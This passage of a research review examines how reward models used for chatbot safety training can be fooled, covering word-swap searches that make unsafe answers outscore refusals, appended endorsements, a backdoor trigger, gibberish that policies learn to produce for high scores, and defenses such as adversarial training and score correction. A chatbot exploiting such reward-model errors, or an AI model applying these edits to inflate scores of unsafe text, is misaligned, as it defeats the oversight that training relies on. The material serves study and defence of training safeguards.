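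High benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model is highly accurate on the safety prompts in *RewardBench 2*, yet the search flipped most of the responses it tried. Wu and colleagues suggest that recent gains on standard benchmarks may partly reflect overfitting. A reward model can do well on unedited responses by relying on cues that are no longer reliable after a few word swaps.

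## Training and correcting reward models to resist edits

One remedy for a reward model that relies on cues a few word swaps can defeat is to add edited texts to its training and penalize it when an edit raises a score. Tamber and colleagues did this with several kinds of edits, using the same preference pairs and the same 3-billion-parameter chatbot as for their undefended model. Most searches for score-raising edits then took longer, and more of them failed. But word swaps suggested by a masked language model still flipped almost nine in ten responses against even the most resistant version.

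### Penalizing edits that raise a score

The defended models keep the usual Bradley-Terry loss and add a second term. During training, the program makes a single edit to every response in the batch, chosen and rejected alike, and scores both versions. If y is the original response and y′ the edited one, the added term is

penalty = w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))².

This squared hinge penalty is zero if the edit doesn't raise the score, and otherwise grows with the square of the increase. The weight w sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss. The same formula works for crude edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences.

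In the HotFlip example, replacing "door" with "gate" raised the score of the lock-picking instructions from −0.8 to 0.1, an increase of 0.9. The square of the increase is 0.81, so with w = 0.5, the medium setting for both crude edits and gradient-guided swaps, the penalty is about 0.41. The calculation doesn't use the refusal's score or require anyone to label the instructions as harmful.

Squaring the increase makes the penalty for small increases very small. At w = 0.5, an edit that adds 0.1 points receives a penalty of 0.005, so 20 such edits would close a two-point margin with a total penalty of 0.1. A single edit that added two points would receive a penalty of 2.0. A search typically works through many small gains, while this training involves only one edit at a time, which may be one reason the training slows searches more than it stops them. A heavier weight helps, since at w = 32,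 the strongest setting for crude edits, the penalty for a 0.1-point increase is 0.32.

### Changing the embeddings

Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the embeddings of the tokens rather than the text itself. It starts with a small random change to the embeddings in the prompt and both responses. It then takes one step in the direction that most increases the Bradley-Terry loss, and so most reduces the margin. If the changed embeddings are further than a set distance ε from the originals, the method moves them back to that limit. Training minimizes the sum of the losses on the original and changed embeddings.

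In the invented example, "door" has the embedding (0.2, 0.5), and the gradient of the score there is (3.0, −1.0). Ignoring the random start, a step of length 0.1 along the gradient leads to about (0.29, 0.47) and raises the estimated score by 0.32. Probably no word has exactly that embedding, so PGD can cover directions that no real swap follows. But it stays close to the original word, while "gate" is about 0.41 away from "door". At medium strength, Tamber and colleagues set ε to about 0.0001, which is probably far less than the distance between two real words.

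In the last method, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model paraphrases each response, and the added term is w · (r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y))², where ỹ is the paraphrase. This term pulls the two scores together and, unlike the hinge penalty, also applies when the paraphrase scores lower than the original.

### Results for the 3-billion-parameter model

Tamber and colleagues also trained a combined model. They applied PGD to every batch and gave each response a crude edit, a gradient-guided swap or an inserted sentence, chosen at random. They left out paraphrasing because it had helped little. All the defended models in this table had medium-strength training.

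| Training | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
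| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The first three columns of results are flip rates for 300 rejected responses. The last column is the share of inserted sentences that raised a chosen response's score at all.

Combined training prevented about a third of the flips from crude edits and gradient-guided swaps, but only seven of the 298 from masked-model swaps. It did lengthen the masked-model searches, from an average of 48.6 steps to 83.1, or from 45 to about 70 among successful searches. At 256 scores per step, an attacker would need about 18,000 scores for a typical flip instead of 11,500. This increase matters only if the developer limits how many scores an outsider can request.

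Tamber and colleagues caution against reading the high success rates as a failure of the training, because they reflect a deliberately large search budget.

Heavier training on gradient-guided swaps alone (w = 16) gave the strongest results, lowering flip rates to 30.3% for crude edits, 42.0% for gradient-guided swaps and 89.7% for masked-model swaps. Heavy training on crude edits did about as well against crude edits (29.7%) but worse against gradient-guided swaps (70.0%) and masked-model swaps (95.0%). The combined model's attack results cover only medium-strength training, so a stronger combination might do better than any of these.

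None of this training used masked-model swaps, which may explain why the swaps remained so effective. Training can reasonably require that scrambled letters or a random sentence never raise a score. Swaps are harder to include because a fluent replacement word can correct a mistake or turn an instruction into a warning, so penalizing every increase would teach the reward model to ignore some real improvements.

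It is also unclear how much of the protection extends to unsafe responses, because the results don't separate them from safe ones. If about 87 of the 300 responses were unsafe, as estimated earlier, the 112 crude-edit searches that failed against the combined model could include all 87 or none. Only nine searches using masked-model swaps failed against the combined model, so at least 78 of the 87 unsafe responses would still have flipped. Against the model with heavy gradient-guided training, 31 of these searches failed, so at least 56 would have flipped.

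The training changed accuracy only slightly. The undefended model scored 65.3% on *RewardBench 2* and 61.3% on a second benchmark of human preferences. The combined model scored 65.1% and 60.7%, and the one with heavy gradient-guided training scored 64.6% and 61.1%. With combined training, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on *RewardBench 2* rose from 70.3% to 71.4%. Differences this small could be due to chance. The scores are also averages over many topics, so gains elsewhere could hide a loss on safety prompts.

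### Protection against other kinds of edits

A defense is of limited use if it works only against the edits used to train it. The table shows some uneven transfer between swap attacks. Training on gradient-guided swaps reduced flips from crude edits by about 20 percentage points, but training on crude edits reduced flips from gradient-guided swaps by only seven. Training on inserted sentences protected against crude edits better than PGD training did, even though inserting a sentence has little in common with scrambling letters.

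Tamber and colleagues also calculated a rank correlation between the strength of the training and the number of steps a flip required. A value of 1 would mean that stronger training always increased the number of steps, and 0 would mean no relationship. For training on gradient-guided swaps, the correlation was 0.91 with crude edits, 0.87 with gradient-guided swaps and 0.72 with masked-model swaps. For PGD, the values ranged from 0.17 to 0.40. The correlation measures how consistent an effect is, but not how large. The heaviest gradient-guided training still left nearly 90% of responses open to masked-model swaps, despite the correlation of 0.72.

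Training on swaps gave little protection against inserted sentences. Medium-strength training on either crude edits or gradient-guided swaps left the success rate of inserted sentences close to 2%. PGD had no consistent effect, with rates of 3.97% at low strength, 1.99% at medium strength and 4.01% at high strength. Only training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated their success.

That result covers only inserted sentences unrelated to the response, though the test sentences differed from those used in training. An endorsement is about the response, and labelers may well have preferred responses that sounded safe. A model could therefore learn to give lower scores for stray facts about geography without learning to ignore praise. Nobody has reported testing these defended models against endorsements, so the drop from 2.33% to 0.03% is little evidence that they would resist the appended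 phrases that flipped many rankings in other experiments.

### Whether paraphrase training works

In the table, training on paraphrases gave almost no protection. Wu and colleagues, however, found that a reward model trained to give paraphrases similar scores also became more resistant to edits it had never been trained on, such as typing errors and misleading code comments.

Their training data consists of human ratings of single responses instead of pairs. If s is the rating, the model minimizes

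loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

with α = 10. Suppose people rated a response 3.0, and the model gives it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.6. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 3.6, so nearly all the pressure is to bring the two scores together. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also trained a model that treats the paraphrase as an extra example with the same rating. In this case, its loss would be only 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

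The next table compares standard training with paraphrase training. It shows the share of pairs each model ranked correctly before and after the edits in *reWordBench*.

| Prompts | Standard, original | Standard, edited | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
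| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The paraphrase-trained model lost less accuracy than the standard model in every category, and it was more accurate on edited text in three of the four. The exception was safety, where its accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for the standard model, but was lower both before and after the edits. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of safety examples in their training data.

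On safety prompts, whether the paraphrase-trained model was more accurate than the standard one depended on the kind of edit. Paraphrases lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the standard model, which would leave it at about 75% and the standard model at about 73%. Treating paraphrases as extra training examples did better, at about 77%. For most other edits, the paraphrase-trained model's lower starting accuracy outweighed the benefit of the training.

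*reWordBench* applies a fixed edit to both responses, while Tamber and colleagues search for the best edits to one of them. In the earlier calculation, a search that gained 0.18 points per step closed a two-point margin in about a dozen steps. If paraphrase training halved every change in score, far fewer rankings might flip under a fixed edit, but the search would still succeed in about two dozen steps, long before step 512. Paraphrase training slowed the real searches a little, raising the average from 97.9 to 128 steps for crude edits and from 48.6 to 61.3 for masked-model swaps.

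The strength of the training differed too. At medium strength, Tamber and colleagues gave the paraphrase penalty a weight of about 0.001, so a paraphrase that moved the score by a full point would add 0.001 to a loss that averages about 0.18. Wu and colleagues used a weight of 10. The weights aren't directly comparable because the two models' losses and score scales differ, but Wu and colleagues' penalty was clearly much stronger relative to the rest of the loss. Tamber and colleagues chose their weights by how well the models predicted preferences on unedited pairs, not by how well they resisted attacks. Even the model trained with their strongest paraphrase setting predicted preferences better than the undefended model, so they might have been able to use a heavier weight without falling below the undefended model's accuracy.

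Both conclusions could therefore be right, because strong paraphrase training may make scores vary less with ordinary rewording and still leave plenty of variation for a search to find. Running the beam search against Wu and colleagues' model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the test and how much from the training. Wu and colleagues expected edits aimed at a particular model to do more damage than their fixed ones.

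### Keeping the scores centered on zero

Hong and colleagues, who trace over-optimization to widely dispersed hidden states, proposed a penalty that needs no edited text. Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization adds up the scores of all responses in a training batch and penalizes totals far from zero, to discourage extreme scores. The constraint is loose, however, because extreme scores can cancel out, as 5 and −5 do.

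The method made reward models more accurate on new prompts and on responses from unfamiliar language models, but the tests didn't include edits designed to raise a score. Bringing scores closer together also wouldn't by itself stop an edit from reversing a ranking, because if the margin between two responses and the gain from the edit shrink by the same factor, the ranking still reverses.

### Training on the reward model's own errors

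The methods so far require someone to decide in advance which edits to train on. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, present a method called REFORM, which instead uses the reward model's scores to find texts that it ranks wrongly.

1. Select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are the pairs with the widest margins. Earlier work suggests that these pairs have a large influence on what a reward model learns.
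2. Take a language model trained on reversed preferences, and have it write a bad response to each prompt while steering it toward high scores.
3. Have a well-behaved language model write a good response to each prompt while steering it toward low scores.
4. Keep the bad responses that outscore the original chosen one and the good responses that score below the original rejected one.
5. Add these to the training data with the correct labels, and train a new reward model from scratch.

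The steering happens one token at a time. For a bad response, the method considers the five most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

r(x, text so far plus the token) + α · log(probability of the token).

Suppose α is 0.5 and the candidate tokens include "pick" and "wire". "Pick" has a probability of 0.5 and results in a score of 0.4, while "wire" has a probability of 0.1 and results in a score of 1.5. Their totals are about 0.05 and 0.35, so the method chooses "wire". The probability term keeps the text from turning into gibberish. When the method considered ten or more tokens, it found more errors among bad responses, but the text became less readable.

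REFORM writes new responses instead of editing old ones, but the results can look like edits. In one example, the prompt asks how to steal someone's personal data. The original rejected response scored 2.84, while a similar one full of misspellings scored 6.03, which makes its estimated odds of being preferred about 24 times higher. Both responses are harmful, but the chosen response, which scored 3.38, also describes ways to steal data, so the example shows score inflation but not a harmful answer outscoring a refusal.

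REFORM was no better than simpler methods, such as making random changes, at finding bad responses with high scores, but it was better at finding good responses with undeservedly low scores.

The robustness test also covers edits to preferred responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model edited the preferred response in each pair in one of four ways: padding it with unnecessary text, or capitalizing, repeating or misspelling its harmful words. A refusal can contain harmful words because it names what it declines to help with. The test measures how many correct rankings the reward model loses when only the preferred response is edited.

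In a workshop version of the paper, Pathmanathan and Huang report that REFORM improved robustness by an average of 35% to 45% across two safety datasets and two sizes of reward model, although robustness to capitalized words got slightly worse. REFORM also did better on average than an earlier method, RRM. It adds only about 10% to the training data, while RRM expands the data to eight times its original size.

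These results show that retraining can keep a good response from losing to a worse one because of repeated or misspelled words, but not that it keeps an unsafe response from gaining points. Training a model not to mark down a refusal for repeating "attack" might make it more lenient toward an unsafe answer that also repeats the word. The high-scoring bad responses in the new training data should counter this effect, but checking that would require editing the unsafe responses and scoring them again.

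Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset has 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs. Retraining from scratch was necessary, because when Pathmanathan and Huang continued training the existing model on only the new examples, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. Another method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to find high-scoring bad responses for the same purpose.

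### Correcting scores without retraining

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses a sparse autoencoder to correct the reward model's scores without changing its weights. The first of its two methods, feature steering, adapts the earlier test of what causes flips to correct them. For every response, it suppresses the same 200 features, which are those that become most active after editing.

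The second method, residual correction, adds a learned adjustment to the original score:

corrected score = r(x, y) + c(x, y).

The adjustment c is a weighted sum of all 16,384 features after standardization. Training fits the weights on flipped pairs and unedited pairs. For a flipped pair, the loss is max(0, 1 − corrected margin), which is zero only when the chosen response leads by at least one point. For an unedited pair, the loss is 0.05 times the sum of the squared adjustments, which discourages changes to scores that were already in the right order.

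Suppose an edited unsafe response scores 0.6 and the edited refusal scores 0.2. If the method subtracts 0.6 from the first score and adds 0.5 to the second, the refusal's margin over the unsafe response rises from −0.4 to 0.7. The refusal now scores higher, as it should, but the loss is still 0.3 because the margin is less than one point.

The results below are for the two Skywork-V2 models on the harmlessness pairs. "Restored" is the share of flipped pairs that returned to the correct order, and "kept" is the share of correctly ranked, unedited pairs that stayed correct.

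| Model and edit | Steering, restored | Steering, kept | Residual correction, restored | Residual correction, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (Llama), rewording | 29.5% | 85.8% | 20.5% | 93.8% |
| 8 billion (Llama), phrases | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 4 billion (Qwen), rewording | 44.0% | 76.8% | 33.3% | 93.5% |
| 4 billion (Qwen), phrases | 60.5% | 74.8% | 95.2% | 93.9% |

Residual correction worked well on appended phrases, but neither method did well on rewording. For the larger model, at least 70% of the reworded pairs stayed in the wrong order. The pairs that recovered are weak evidence that the repair was targeted, because suppressing random features had also restored about a third of the reworded pairs in the backdoored model.

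After calibration on reworded pairs, steering also reduced accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, from 87.0% to 81.4% for the larger model and from 83.0% to 59.6% for the smaller one. Residual correction left both models' accuracy almost unchanged.

Whether a correction is worth using depends on how common flips are. Suppose that edits have flipped 10 out of 1,000 pairs and the larger model ranks the other 990 correctly. If all the flips came from appended phrases, residual correction would repair about eight of them and break about 39 correct rankings. If they came from rewording, it would repair two and break 61. The repairs would outnumber the new errors only if more than about 5% of the pairs had flipped for appended phrases, or about 23% for rewording. Many of the test pairs are close calls, so the correction might break fewer rankings when one response is a clear refusal. The stable *RewardBench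 2* accuracy also suggests this.

A developer could apply the correction only to suspicious responses, but would first need to identify them. The paper's detector needs two responses to the same prompt, whereas a reward model usually scores one at a time.

The correction partly carried over to new phrases. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested it on endorsements and warnings written as editors' notes, which used different vocabulary from those in training. The correction restored 68.7% of the larger Skywork model's flipped pairs, down from 81.3%.

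Correcting several kinds of edits at once was harder. On the backdoored model, a single residual correction trained on reworded pairs, appended phrases and the backdoor's secret word restored only 17.1% of the flipped pairs. Separate corrections had restored 26.6% of the pairs flipped by rewording, 92.0% of those flipped by appended phrases and 21.3% of those flipped by the secret word. If the mixture included every flipped pair, using the right correction for each kind would have restored about 35%. Feature steering restored 78.0% of the mixture, mainly because most of the flips came from the secret word, which steering corrects well.

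All these tests used edits designed to fool the original, uncorrected reward model. An attacker who could see the corrected scores could run the same beam search on them, since the search needs only a number to maximize. The recovery rates don't show how long such a search would take or how often it would fail.

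## What happens when a language model is trained against the reward model

A search can find high-scoring versions of unsafe responses, but RLHF might never produce them. The policy learns only from texts it writes, and the KL penalty lowers the reward for texts that the starting model would be unlikely to write. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce long series of odd word swaps. A policy can much more easily learn a short habit that raises scores on many prompts, such as a stock phrase, and at least one commercial chatbot has learned a harmless one. But no published training run appears to show a chatbot becoming more harmful because small edits had inflated the scores of unsafe responses.

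### What an unlikely text costs

Under the optimal policy, a response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. If an edit makes a response n nats less likely under π_ref, the optimal policy therefore favors the edited version only if the edit raises the reward by more than β · n. Nats measure probability on a natural logarithmic scale, so a response that is 5 nats less likely is e^5, or about 148, times less likely.

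Masked-model swaps took an average of about 49 steps to flip the undefended reward model that Tamber and colleagues trained. Suppose each swap adds 5 nats to the KL divergence. The 49 swaps then add 245 nats, and with β = 0.01 they have to raise the reward by 2.45 to offset the KL penalty. The table compares them with two smaller edits, whose KL values are also assumptions.

| Edit | Cost in nats | Break-even gain, β = 0.01 | Break-even gain, β = 0.02 |
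|---|---|---|---|
| 49 unlikely swaps | 245 | 2.45 | 4.90 |
| One unlikely swap | 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A stock sentence that the starting model adds to one response in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

With β this small, the optimal policy changes abruptly around the break-even point. The edited text would be e^45 times less probable than the original if the 49 swaps added 2.0 to the reward, and e^55 times more probable if they added 3.0. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with both values of β in the table and measured rewards in standard deviations of the untrained chatbot's scores. A gain of 2.45 would be large on that scale, but the penalty alone doesn't rule it out.

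The KL penalty can be far larger for texts built from scratch. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for a Llama 2 chatbot's own responses. But a chatbot that always wrote this sequence would have a KL divergence of about 1,340 nats from the original. With β = 0.01, the penalty would be 13.4, while the reward would rise by only 1.9. The gain would exceed the penalty only if β were below about 0.0014.

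### Whether the policy would ever write it

The formula describes perfect training, which takes every possible text into account, but real training uses only a sample. Tamber and colleagues trained on batches of 128 prompts with four responses each, for roughly 640 steps, so each chatbot wrote about 330,000 responses. The starting model would write a version of a response with a particular set of 49 unlikely swaps about once for every 10^106 times it wrote the original. Even if any of 16 different words would work at each of the 49 positions, it would write a version with working swaps only about once for every 10^47 originals.

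Training can find the swaps one at a time. If one swap raises the score, the policy makes it more often and can then try adding a second, much as the beam search does. But the beam search works on a single response for up to 512 steps, whereas these training runs went through the prompts only once. The policy therefore couldn't return to a response and improve it, and could learn only changes that also raised scores on other prompts.

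The stock sentence in the table is such a change. If the starting model adds it to one response in 10,000, about 33 of the 330,000 responses would contain it even before training made it more common. The sentence would also fit almost any prompt. The endorsements that flipped many rankings in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* are edits of this kind, though that paper didn't train a policy to see whether it would start adding them.

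Some training methods give a tiny score increase as much weight as a huge one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and calculates for each

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely. If three responses score 1.0 and a fourth scores 1.1 because of an extra phrase, the fourth has an advantage of about 1.7. Its advantage would be the same if the phrase had raised its score to 11. An edit much too weak to make an unsafe answer outscore a refusal could therefore still spread if the responses in the group would otherwise score about the same. Tamber and colleagues used a different method that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which gives small differences less weight.

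The same limit on what a policy can learn also protects safety-trained chatbots, because they rarely write harmful answers that training could reinforce. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested this by putting two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training into an environment that rewarded harmful behavior. Both learned to exploit it about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while chatbots of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. This suggests that safety training, rather than size, provided the protection. It also suggests that a reward model's errors about unsafe answers matter most when the policy already gives such answers fairly often, for instance under jailbreak prompts or early in its training.

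### A habit that spread in a commercial chatbot

OpenAI found that one of its reward signals favored the words "goblin" and "gremlin" after its models began mentioning these creatures unusually often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It compared training outputs for the same task with and without the words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to be higher for outputs that contained them.

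The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The reward applied only when this personality was active, but during training the mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which outputs from reinforcement learning became examples for later rounds of training, which strengthened the habit.

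This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can find and spread a small verbal cue that raises scores on many prompts. But the words were harmless, and the case didn't involve a choice between a refusal and an unsafe answer. OpenAI also mentions only a "reward signal", which might have come from a learned reward model, a language-model judge or something else.

### Over-optimization

Researchers had studied the effects of training against an imperfect reward model well before the swap searches. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to avoid the cost of human labels. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses for the proxy's score and measured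 how the gold score changed.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-N sampling: d · (a − b · d)
reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-N sampling. The KL divergence for N candidates is log N − (N − 1)/N, so picking the best of 16 gives a gold score of 0.99. The gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. It falls because, as candidates are added, the one with the highest proxy score is increasingly one that the proxy overrates rather than a better one.

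Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. In the swap attacks, by contrast, Skywork reward models with 1 and 8 billion parameters were about equally easy to flip. The two findings are compatible, because a larger reward model may make fewer mistakes on text that a policy is likely to write but still make many on text that only a search would find.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, but it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more generally, the penalty limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model's errors but doesn't steer the policy toward improvements that people would value.

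Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. How much preference data a policy needs to move a given distance from its starting point safely is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for dataset size, and offers a theoretical model that treats dataset size and distance separately.

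These experiments measured overall quality, so a falling gold score could mean that answers became wordy, repetitive or wrong without becoming dangerous. Gao and colleagues warned that their policies, most of which had 1.2 billion parameters, were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The curves might not hold for models that can do so.

### Rare texts with extreme scores

The KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model makes errors that are rare but enormous. Suppose the starting model writes some useless text once in a million responses, and the reward model gives it a score of 1,000. A policy that writes this text once in a hundred responses gains about 10 units of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08 nats because the other 99% of its responses haven't changed, so the penalty at β = 0.01 is about 0.0008 units.

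Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Some policies then get arbitrarily high rewards with a KL divergence close to zero, although their responses are no better than the starting model's. The term "catastrophic Goodhart" in the paper's title refers to this outcome. It comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

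To check whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two models, including Starling, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. If errors are light-tailed and also unrelated to true quality, a policy trained with a KL penalty does improve. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the second condition holds, and suggest that this is why the curves fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In the earlier two-property model of safety scores, for example, texts that gain points by sounding cautious might be harmful more often than texts that gain none.

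Random samples also reveal little about the highest score that a determined search could reach. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained chatbots to produce text that is meaningless to people but scores higher than good answers. Their method puts a fixed code between the chatbot and the reward model:

1. The chatbot writes several responses to a prompt.
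2. A program replaces every token with another one, using the same substitutions throughout training.
3. The reward model scores the resulting gibberish.
4. GRPO makes the chatbot more likely to write the responses whose coded versions scored highest.

For example, the code might always turn "door" into a fragment of Czech and "the" into a piece of computer code. Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of code. One shuffles the vocabulary at random, and the other pairs a chatbot with a reward model that has a different tokenizer, so the same token number stands for different text in each. Zhang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, and the attack requires only the reward model's scores.

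They trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. In the table, a response succeeds if it scores higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Both reward models are Skywork-V2 models with 8 billion parameters. The one built on Llama is the larger Skywork-V2 model from the earlier experiments.

| Text | Mean score, Llama-based | Success | Mean score, Qwen-based | Success |
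|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | n/a | 8.12 | n/a |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, different tokenizers | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

Random tokens scored badly, so these reward models don't simply favor unfamiliar text. Before training, responses coded with the shuffled vocabulary scored even lower with the Llama-based model, averaging −18.15. GRPO could still make progress because it compares responses only within a group, and one piece of gibberish always scores slightly higher than the others. The test prompts were new to the chatbots, so the chatbots had learned habits that work across prompts. Asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one chatbot produced repeated programming terms mixed with scraps of several languages. This response scored 43.75, compared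 with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

The highest scores depended on length. Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses from the different-tokenizer attack on the Llama-based model at intervals of 256 tokens. At 1,792 tokens, the average score was about 7, well below the average for GPT-5's answers. At the full 2,048 tokens, it was more than 30. An ordinary policy that produced most of such a response would gain nothing over one that gave a good answer, which makes the full response harder to reach through small steps in training.

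The penalty would also matter in ordinary training. At β = 0.01, the gain of 26.3 points over GPT-5's answers would offset the penalty on 2,630 nats of divergence, or about 1.3 nats per token in a 2,048-token response. The sequence found by Kwa and colleagues diverged by about 10 nats per token. Repetitive gibberish could diverge much less, since language models easily predict the next repetition, so the penalty might not rule it out. The larger obstacle is that an ordinary chatbot has no code to scramble its words, so it would have to start writing such text on its own.

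The winning responses in this experiment were gibberish and contained no instructions that anyone could follow, so the experiment doesn't show that readable unsafe text can win. The prompts covered things like creative writing and factual questions, and a developer would notice immediately if a chatbot began to answer this way. It would be more worrying if adding gibberish after a readable unsafe answer could raise that answer's score, but Zhang and colleagues replaced the whole response and didn't test this.

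### Training a policy to find the errors

The code is not necessary for finding high-scoring nonsense. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe Adv-RM, which trains a chatbot to look for a reward model's errors in ordinary text and then uses what it finds to retrain the reward model. The attacker can't know which responses people would dislike, so the method uses disagreement with a second reward model as a substitute. If r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ the score from the second one, the attacker's reward is

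r₁ − λ · r₂ if r₁ is above a threshold, and r₁ minus a large constant otherwise.

The threshold is the average score of the starting chatbot's responses to the same prompt, and λ is about 10. All scores are standardized so that zero is average. Suppose the threshold is 0, λ is 10 and the constant is 25. A good answer that scores 2.0 on the first reward model and 1.5 on the second gives the attacker a reward of 2.0 − (10 × 1.5) = −13. A bad answer that scores 1.0 on the first and −2.0 on the second gives 1.0 + (10 × 2.0) = 21. An answer that scores −1.0 on the first is below the threshold, so it gives −1.0 − 25 = −26 regardless of its score on the second. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that score well only on the first reward model.

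The attack counted as successful if the reward model ranked the attacker's response above one that judges preferred. This table gives the success rates according to human judges, who assessed 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced a response.

| Reward model | Adv-RM attacker | Ordinary policy, trained for too long | Synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters (Gemma) | 100% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
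| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters (Llama) | 83.0% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion parameters | 78.9% | 17.7% | 17.9% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to responses without punctuation. Language-model judges mostly confirmed the results, but one of them put the attacker's success rate against the 70-billion-parameter model at only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues think that some of the same tricks may have worked on the judges.

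The middle column is the most relevant to RLHF. Its policies were trained on the reward model's score alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Bukharin and colleagues report that, in a related experiment with simulated preferences, such a policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Ordinary training thus seems to expose far fewer serious errors than an attacker looking for them would, though it did expose some.

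The low rates for synonym swaps don't contradict the rates above 90% that Tamber and colleagues got with masked-model swaps. The synonym-swap method made up to 100 altered versions of a response and kept the ones whose scores rose most, whereas Tamber and colleagues' beam search could score more than 131,000 versions and build on the best ones.

To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the attacker's responses with better-than-average responses from the starting chatbot, labeled the attacker's responses as rejected, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the resulting chatbots worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another.

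RLHF kept improving the chatbot for two to three times as many steps with the repaired reward models as with a conventional reward model. The best chatbot produced during training was only slightly better, at least in the experiment with simulated preferences, so the main benefit was that training became less likely to go wrong. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF.

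It is uncertain whether this would help with unsafe responses, because the tests used general prompts and measured overall quality. The repaired reward model's accuracy on the safety part of *RewardBench* barely changed, from 85.4% to 85.1%. The method can also miss errors that the two reward models share, because the attacker gets no reward for a response that both overrate. If both models have learned from similar data to treat a cautious tone as a sign of safety, they could both overrate an unsafe answer written in that tone.

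### RLHF with hardened reward models

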